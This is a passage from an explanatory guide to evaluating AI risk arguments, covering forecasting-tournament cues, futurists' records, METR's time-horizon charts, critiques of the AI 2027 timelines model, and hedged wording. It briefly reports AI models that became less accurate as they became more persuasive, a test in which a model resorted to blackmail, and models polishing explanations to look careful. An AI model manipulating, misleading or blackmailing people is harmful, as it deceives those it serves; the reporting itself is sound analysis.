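| What a reader could know | What it predicts | Correlation | Approximate diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one explanation | That forecast | About 0 | 1.0 |
| Readers' ratings of one explanation, ACE | That forecast | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Readers' ratings of one explanation, 2025 experiment | That forecast | 0.19 | 1.3 |
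| Quality score for one explanation, ACE | That forecast | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Forecaster's use of comparison classes | Forecaster's accuracy | 0.18 to 0.32 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Forecaster's dialectical complexity | Forecaster's accuracy | 0.20 to 0.28 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Quality score over a season | Forecaster's accuracy | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | Forecaster's accuracy | 0.70 | 2.9 |

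The rows overlap, so multiplying the ratios together would give a misleading result. The most useful fact in the table is the forecaster's past accuracy, which does not depend on how the argument is written.

An adviser who uses a chatbot to assess an argument should ask it about many patterns at once, because a chatbot asked only whether an essay is biased may well say yes whatever the essay is like. When the researchers asked GPT-4o only whether an explanation oversimplified, it found at least some oversimplification in 494 of 500 cases. When they asked only whether the probability failed to match the reasoning, it found a clear mismatch in 497. This did not happen when the model scored all sixty patterns together, probably because seeing the alternatives helped it tell them apart.

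### When the facts are there to persuade

Verifiable facts go with accuracy in tournaments, where forecasters gain nothing by misleading anyone. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where the aim is to persuade. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

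The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best. It moved opinions 2.29 points further than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, compared with 1.37 points for the next-best instruction. The team also fact-checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that training and instructions that made the models more persuasive consistently made their claims less accurate.

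Accuracy here means whether the claims were true when the model made them, not whether a forecast comes true. The models also had no reputation to protect, while a human author who expects critics to check a report may be more careful. But an AI risk case resembles these conversations more than a tournament entry in one respect, because its author usually wants to change the reader's mind. The reader therefore has more reason to check some of the facts.

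Checking a few facts takes little effort. A reader who checks ten randomly chosen claims has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false claim if a fifth of the document's claims are false, but only about a 40% chance if one in twenty is false. Finding no errors in the sample is therefore much stronger evidence against the higher error rate than against the lower one.

### Long-range technology forecasts

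AI risk cases often look many years ahead, and the tournaments include no comparable forecasts. The closest record comes from books about future technology. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted accelerating progress since 1990, has a reputation for accuracy, much of which rests on a claim by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were off by only a year or two, which together make 86%. A strict count of the list Diamandis cited gives about 7%.

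Under the same strict grading, about 10% of the predictions in Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) were correct, as were 3% of those in roughly the first half of Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997). The grader took these names from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and so did not choose them for being right or wrong. A prediction counts as correct if what it described had happened by the stated time, even if the author's reasons were mistaken. The grader excluded claims that something "may" happen, because no outcome could refute them. All the figures are one person's judgments, and a more lenient grader would give more partial credit.

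Many of the failures came from extending a growth curve with great confidence. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it did not rise sharply. Under the same grading, the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right. He made them in 2004 about the next five to ten years of the software industry, where he worked. The comparison favors Yegge a little, because the grader chose him for his reputation for good predictions.

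Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reads the record of futurists more favorably. For his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, he commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov did well and Heinlein badly, and saw no reason in the results to give up on long-range forecasting. He also argued that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than the casual remarks of novelists, because AI forecasters can draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours and considered counterarguments. Many of them have also done calibration training, which is practice in giving probabilities that match how often things happen.

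The argument from effort is the weakest of these. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years for *Visions*. Alvin Toffler spent five years visiting laboratories and interviewing hundreds of experts for *Future Shock* (1970), which predicted human colonies in the ocean well before 2000. In ACE, too, length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. Karnofsky's appeal to attention to counterarguments is stronger, because such attention has at least a modest link to accuracy in the tournaments.

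Surveys avoid relying on one author's pet idea, but they don't help much if most of the experts share the same mistake. Kaku's *Visions* had a similar strength, since he presented it as the emerging consensus of scientists. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* quotes the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor, who points to research on when combining forecasts is useful and says that predictions of AGI's arrival are very far from meeting the conditions. Training probably does help at short range. Karvetski and Meinel's preprint estimates that a course on base rates and overconfidence raised forecasters' accuracy in ACE by about 0.09 standard deviations. That is a small gain on questions that resolved within about a year, and it doesn't show that training would improve a forecast for 2050.

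The low hit rates also count less against probabilities than against flat predictions. If 7% of a futurist's bold claims come true, the record is terrible if the claims were stated as facts, but perfectly calibrated if each was given a 7% chance. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt a confident date for superintelligence, or a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027*, whose early dates have already passed. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

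Good records need the same scrutiny. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made rash claims. This is strong evidence that he can recognize a rash claim. But someone who always bets against big changes unless they are nearly certain will have an excellent record until one happens. For the same reason, a skeptic's long run of correct predictions that nothing dramatic will happen is limited evidence about superintelligence.

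### Short questions and unprecedented events

In the 2019 tournament, the average question stayed open for 97 days. Forecasters who get results every few months can learn which habits work and drop the rest, but they can't do this with a forecast for 2036. The organizers of these studies also scored people on accuracy, which gave them a strong reason to be accurate. Karvetski and Meinel's team warns that cues from a tournament may not carry over to settings where writers mix analysis with advocacy.

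Choosing a comparison class is especially hard for an event without precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which spread without threatening human survival. An alarmed writer might prefer past meetings between societies of very unequal power, which often ended badly for the weaker one. Both sides could cite real cases and frequencies and score well for statistical reasoning. They disagree about which class AI belongs to, and no tournament has measured who tends to be right about that. A writer who defends the choice of class and shows what the answer would be under a rival one helps the reader more than one who offers a single base rate.

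Past accuracy is also less useful for judging AI risk claims. It was the best predictor in ACE because next season's questions resembled last season's. The superforecasters' strong records did not help them persuade the specialists in their four-month debate. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting elections over three months carries over to forecasting the effects of superintelligence over thirty years, or how useful that skill is compared with knowledge of the field.

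### Imitation

The ACE organizers randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, which came close to testing whether writers can adopt the features of accurate explanations without becoming more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote explanations that were almost 50% longer, with more statistical reasoning and more verifiable facts, but their forecasts were practically no more accurate. The samples are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, such as the 0.09 from the earlier study, and these forecasters were presumably sincerely trying to do better.

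Some ACE forecasters were also told that they would be judged on how well their explanations followed ACE's guidelines. According to the preprint by Karvetski and Meinel's team, this made explanations about 21 words longer but improved accuracy by only about 0.04 standard deviations, less than half as much as training did.

Language models make imitation far easier. All sixty descriptions are public, and the 2026 team estimates that a recent frontier model could score a short explanation on all of them for about two cents. A writer could score a draft, ask the model to fix the weak spots, and repeat until the draft read like a careful forecaster's, without changing the forecast or learning anything new about the subject. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness* that language models can already turn technical outputs about how an AI system reached its answer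 into explanations that score highly for plausibility and coherence. Their subtitle calls such explanations "trust heuristics rather than decision aids."

People wrote the ACE tournament explanations before such tools existed, so the ratios in the table are probably too high for a document written today by someone who wants to look careful. None of these studies tested explanations that authors had polished to score well, so the size of the error is unknown.

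An author can easily adopt a tentative tone or begin a paragraph with "however". A comparison class is harder to fake, because a reader can look up the cases and ask why others are missing. Past accuracy is the hardest to fake, provided that the author did not choose which predictions to count. A reader can ask for a complete list of an author's dated predictions, including the wrong ones, and treat a refusal or a short list of successes as a reason for doubt.

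## Checking charts and forecasting models

A chart can make an argument look scientific, and some readers may believe the argument more for that reason alone. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink tested this in 2014 by asking people to read about a new medicine. Some also saw a simple chart that repeated figures from the text. In the first experiment, 97% of those who saw the chart believed the medicine would work, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. Each group had about 30 people, so the gap is roughly nine people.

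Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the experiment four times with a total of 623 people. Text with the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt. Dragicevic and Jansen also examined another explanation for the original result, that a chart helps people judge how well the medicine works. Their chart seemed to improve understanding. The improvement was probably very small, but clearly larger than any gain in persuasion.

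A clear chart may still win more trust than a confusing one. In an experiment in *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022), participants invested tickets in companies that pitched their strategies with scatterplots. They put more tickets into a company whose points were easy to see than one whose points were "camouflaged", and said they trusted it more. Clarity can help bad data as much as good data, since a designer can draw both equally cleanly. But in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, visuals made messages only slightly more persuasive on average, so an adviser gains more from checking what a chart plots than from distrusting it for looking scientific.

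### Time horizons and the log scale

One of the most influential charts in the AI debate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

The chart plots each AI's time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several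 times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's curve for the success rate p is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. The same AI can therefore appear on one chart at 12 hours and on another at about one, so a reader needs to know which success rate the chart uses. Experts mix these up too. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story in *AI 2027*, once posted a graph of 50% horizons with an 80% label, and fixed it when a critic pointed out the error.

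METR's chart usually has a logarithmic (log) scale on its vertical axis, so each equal step up multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Going from 15 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 15 to 30 hours. Exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at a constant pace, appears as a straight line. A line that bends upward means faster growth, which forecasters call superexponential. Ten more doublings multiply the horizon by 1,024, even though a short extension of a straight line looks cautious on the chart.

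Equal steps on the axis of METR's time-horizon chart are not necessarily equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has a vertical axis on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. If that is right, it weakens claims that AI is "hitting the wall" as much as claims that it is improving exponentially.

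### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with five research appendices. One of them, the timelines forecast, estimates when companies will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its two main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. Jurkovic also co-wrote METR's time horizon paper.

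The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months and ends when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that threshold at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland at 10 years. The forecasters then added a few months for the AI to become cheap. They gave about 40% probability each to exponential growth and to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

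titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned that description into an equation. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym and read the model's code in their spare time. Call the starting horizon H0, the first doubling time T0, and the fraction by which each doubling shortens α. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives the time elapsed:

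t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for the number of doublings gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2^n, so

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Because the exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), the horizon rises steeply as t grows and the bracket shrinks toward zero. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T0/α, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months with the model's numbers.

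| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 42 | 13.7 million hours | 161 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

After three years, one curve reaches tasks that would take a person about five years of full-time work, while the other reaches tasks of about a week and a half. After one year, the two curves are almost the same. METR's error bars usually cover a factor of two in each direction, so a year of new data could not have distinguished them.

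The curve becomes infinite after a time of T0/α, which does not depend on the starting horizon. An AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve, those doublings would take 44 months, and the horizon would become infinite a month later. A Reddit user ran the forecast's code with this starting value. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

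The choice of threshold also has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, but counting 167 working hours to a month, the superexponential curve reaches the lower threshold after 29 months and the higher one after 37. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be 28 months instead of eight. A reader might take the 80-fold difference in thresholds as a sign of great uncertainty about the date.

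titotal grants that a curve which eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the model stops at its threshold before the horizon becomes infinite. The complaint is that such an odd curve needs strong evidence, and the forecast gave little. Its authors noted that METR had measured a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025 and 7 months for 2019–2025, but many curves fit a recent speedup. They also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because a longer project needs few additional skills. titotal doubts this, since language models learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Neither side had measurements of how hard such long tasks are for an AI.

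Another argument was that companies now release AIs sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make the true trend slower than the trend in release dates, because the older AIs existed well before they were released. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

### Whether the graph shows the model's curve

Many people learned of the forecast through a single graph, which showed METR's data with a curve bending upward. It appeared in a side note to the story, on why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo shared later versions online. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that a new AI's result was consistent with it, but that it was far too early to tell.

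titotal searched the code and found no trace of this graph. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, whereas the model used 10%. In the formula, that change moves the point where the curve becomes infinite from 45 months to 30. A later version of the graph showed 50% horizons, although the model forecast only 80% horizons. Lifland confirmed that the graph was meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. He then plotted it against simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it was not representative.

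The curve was a sketch, and nobody had compared new AIs with what the model forecast, yet readers treated each one that landed near the curve as a successful prediction. Anyone relying on a forecasting graph can ask its author for the equation and parameters, calculate two or three values, and see whether they fall on the line. If they don't, the graph cannot support the forecast, though the forecast may still be right. A sketch is harmless if its author labels it as one.

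Kokotajlo has since explained that the team first set the story in 2027 based on his own estimate and a crude early version of the modeling, then used the published timelines model mostly as a sanity check. They could have changed the story if the model had given a very different answer, but a check like this supports the date less than a model that produced it would. Few readers of the graph would have known that the model was used this way.

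### Which points are on it

The original graph left out the two earliest AIs in METR's data, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also placed the latest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15. The authors told titotal that they had dropped GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. But the graph kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was only 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. When the authors restored the missing points in a later version, the curve fitted less well.

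Authors sometimes have good reasons for leaving out old data. METR reports a separate trend for AIs released since 2023 because growth seems to have sped up. An honest author states one rule for excluding data, applies it to every point, and shows the result with and without the excluded points. METR publishes its raw data, so readers can check any graph that uses it for missing points.

A chart that leaves out no data points may still rest on little data in the range that matters. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading AIs of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's original task set had only 14 tasks of that length.

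### A curve fit that the code did not use

The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". Its first step is to forecast when an AI will score 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance, on RE-Bench, METR's collection of machine-learning research tasks. The appendix showed a logistic curve, which rises, slows and levels off, through the scores so far. It gave an 80% range for that date of early 2026 to early 2027.

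titotal found nothing in the code that used this curve. Each forecaster had entered a range directly. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal concluded that the data had played a very small part in the forecast, although half of the method's name referred to them.

In the first version of the critique, titotal called this a clear falsehood, saying the write-up had left out the forecasters' own ranges, but they were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal withdrew the word and apologized, but still thinks the write-up gave readers the impression that the fitted curve fed into the simulation. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have explained the adjustment, and defended using judgment to correct a mechanical fit. A table in a long appendix is easy to overlook, which is a reason to ask the authors before accusing them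 of hiding something.

The critic titotal's own fit shows why some judgment is necessary. The forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at 2.0. When titotal let the software choose the ceiling, it chose one close to the scores AIs had already reached. Lifland answered that the resulting ceiling of 0.5 made no sense because METR's reference solutions score 1.0. titotal did not believe the result either, and used it to show that early data on a logistic curve hardly constrain where it will level off.

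The authors had also reported that changing the ceiling made little difference, but they had only tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. All of these are above the 1.5 target, and AIs would never reach the target if the ceiling were below 1.5. A claim that a result is "robust" to an assumption applies only to the range of values the author tried.

### What the free parameters do

A free parameter is a number that the forecaster chooses, or fits to the data, because nobody has measured it directly. Complicated models have many. titotal counted nine in the simpler method and about five more in the other. METR's available data then had 11 points.

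The number of parameters matters less than how much each one changes the forecast. α is the clearest example. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if α is 5%, 45 months if it is 10%, and 22.5 months if it is 20%. The original model fixed α at 10% in every simulation, so its range of dates did not reflect uncertainty about α. Lifland's next version let α vary.

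Later models still have this problem. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that changing a similar parameter in the AI Futures Project's newer model can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and would do so increasingly. It applied this speedup to every scenario, so even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. titotal tested the assumption by running the equation backward, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the appendix was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. An adviser can ask any forecaster to check a model against the past, which requires no view about the future.

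Lifland did not have time to examine this part of the critique in depth, though he said the speedup seemed reasonable to him. Free parameters are not a fault in themselves, since a forecaster who simply extends METR's straight line is also choosing to assume that nothing will speed progress up or slow it down.

### What a rival curve gives

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data. One was the superexponential curve, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of about 4.6 months and an α of 8.38%. The other, which titotal made up for the purpose and named "quadexp", also had three parameters and also grew faster than exponentially. The two fitted the existing data almost equally well. By 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

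To show how wide the choice is, titotal drew six curves, each with an argument for it that might sound plausible:

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median parameters | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
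| "Quadexp" | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them. Lifland agreed that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but found "quadexp" less plausible than the one in the forecast. Since anyone can invent a curve that passes through 11 points, a rival fit is not evidence that a forecast is wrong. It shows that the data cannot choose between the two, so the case for either has to come from an argument about what drives AI progress.

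Anyone who draws a leveling-off curve to reassure people has the same problem. METR rejects logistic fits to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data could produce very different ceilings. METR's original paper also compared the exponential with a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, another type that becomes infinite at a definite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either. Readers can judge an author's choice of curve more easily when they also see the curves that fitted worse.

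### The authors' replies

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and he replied publicly the same day for himself and Kokotajlo. They offered titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct most of them, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In Lifland's updated model, the two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

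They defended publishing the model partly by arguing that it let other people see where their estimates came from and criticize them. That argument has some force, since titotal found the errors by reading the public code, and readers have nothing to check when a forecaster gives only a date. Open code deserves credit because it lets readers find out how much a forecast depends on guesses, though it does not make the forecast accurate.

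They also argued that no better model existed. Ben West, a reader, asked titotal which less flawed model people should base their decisions on. Another reader answered that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake that of the United States. titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland basically agreed about timelines, but added that people still need at least a rough idea of how likely each possibility is. A policymaker can accept both points by using the model as one of several and giving it little weight. But the best available model can still be far off if all the models are weak.

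The team's later models use other measures alongside time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would need. Its members now prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

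Estimates of the present uplift vary widely, and the result depends on which one is used. The model gives 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in one METR study, and 13 months from 4, the average in an internal Anthropic survey. Because the model cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, a wrong guess about the present uplift visibly changes the answer, by a year or so.

### METR's account of its own graph

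METR's staff have published longer lists of caveats about time horizons than many of their critics have. In the January post, one of the paper's main authors wrote that people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new AI was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

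The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Using the same method, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is often messy and depends on knowledge of a particular project. METR compares its human timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a day of an experienced employee's work. A horizon of X hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than X, because some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more.

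A March 2026 note from METR (2026) shows how much the analysis can affect the results. Correcting a mistake in METR's fitting method lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. The difference came mostly from a few RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had not trained on them.

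In another test in the note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was better than its real performance. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushes the 50% point further out, so removing them made the curve drop more steeply. METR thinks that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly keep the results within its wide confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

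In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was about 250 working hours and Lifland's about 20,000. METR's author questions what a horizon of several years would mean, because long projects usually involve other people and METR's tasks do not.

*Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer's *Against the METR graph*|Transformer, makes a harsher case.

 

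The article objects that the tasks are contrived, which METR admits, and that the human timings come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. It also warns that flawed research can persuade even experts if it has a "sheen of rigor" and supports a story they already accept. The objection about timings has some basis, because METR had no usable human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

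METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Changing the tasks affected the doubling time more. When METR (2026) moved to a bigger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over three years, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, and one of 131 days multiplies it by about 330.

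METR released a new version of the chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure." The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that AIs do worse where success takes judgment. For instance, METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

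Skeptics' charts need the same checks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, Naam finds that time horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR horizons in this comparison were converted from scores on a different index of AI ability, not measured by METR.

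Even if the ratio is right, a large gap can mean a fairly short delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 22 months at METR's rate of 131 days each if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October. If the slower growth continues, the delay will keep getting longer, so the growth rate on real work is the number to ask for.

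## Checking probabilities and hedged language

Charts and models leave a good deal of uncertainty, which an author can express with a hedge or a single probability. A hedge is wording or a numerical range that limits the strength of a claim, such as "may", "in our tests" or "between 2028 and 2035". A single probability might be a p(doom) of 10%. Authors often fear that admitting doubt will make them less believable. If they are right, they have a reason to leave out their doubts, and readers should expect many arguments to sound more certain than their authors are.

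### What a hedge costs the author

Readers trust an author somewhat less when a figure is vaguely hedged, but only slightly less when it comes with a numerical range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, showed people short texts containing a statistic, such as an estimate that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

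Across four such experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A randomly chosen reader of the plain figure would trust it more than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the vague sentence about 65% of the time. Trust in the people who produced the number fell less, by 0.03 standard deviations for the range and 0.21 for the vague sentence. The team also showed 1,531 readers of the BBC News website one of three versions of a real article. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure about as much as readers of the other two versions did.

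When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was did not reliably change. The word "estimated" on its own had no detectable effect. Someone reading an AI risk case may therefore give the author credit for including a range without noticing that it runs from 1% to 90%.

Arguments about AI risk concern the future, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. They then showed 2,309 people in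 Britain either a current figure for daily deaths or a projection for the coming week. Readers found a projection of 591 deaths as credible with a range of 371 to 1,081 as without one. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either study.

A week is a short time, though, and the ranges came from statistical models that readers had reason to respect. Nobody has run the same test on a range around the probability of extinction by 2100.

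Hedged wording also slightly lowers credibility when no number is involved. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine in three forms. The first was a general statement, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." The second added a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that", and the third used the past tense. On a five-point scale, people rated the hedged findings 0.14 points less credible than the general ones, equivalent to one reader in seven rating them a point lower. They rated the past-tense findings 0.05 points more credible than the general ones.

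The figures pool 432 people with 100 runs of two chatbots, which Peters and colleagues treated as extra participants. ChatGPT-5 seemed to mark hedged findings down more than laypeople did, so the effect among humans may be slightly smaller than 0.14. When asked which wording best reports a solid finding, 64% of the people chose "the study suggests" and only 6% chose the general statement. They disliked "might", which some found uninformative.

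The past tense is useful in writing about AI because it limits a claim to what someone observed. Readers may take "AI models resort to blackmail" to apply to every model in every setting, while "The model resorted to blackmail in a test" reports a single event. In these experiments, the narrower wording did not reduce credibility.

### How hedges get lost

Policymakers often see an AI risk case only in summary, and AI systems increasingly write those summaries. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash retell a text 100 times, as in the telephone game. Each time, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words and kept roughly a third of the 26 details being tracked. Place names survived, but hedges such as "likely to increase" had a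 half-life of one retelling.

In another of their experiments, ten texts about artificial sweeteners contained the same facts but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 retellings, all ten had reached nearly the same moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a ten-point scale. Human readers judged the retold versions more credible than the originals. Credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of seven for the tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the certain one.

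Readers can't use confidence as a cue if a summary makes every author sound moderately confident. In the forecasting tournaments, flat certainty was the feature most strongly linked to inaccurate forecasts. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a single family of models, and few documents pass through 100 retellings. But the hedges in the news article mostly disappeared at the start of the chain, so even one summary could lose them. Anyone relying on a probability or a caveat has reason to check it in the original.

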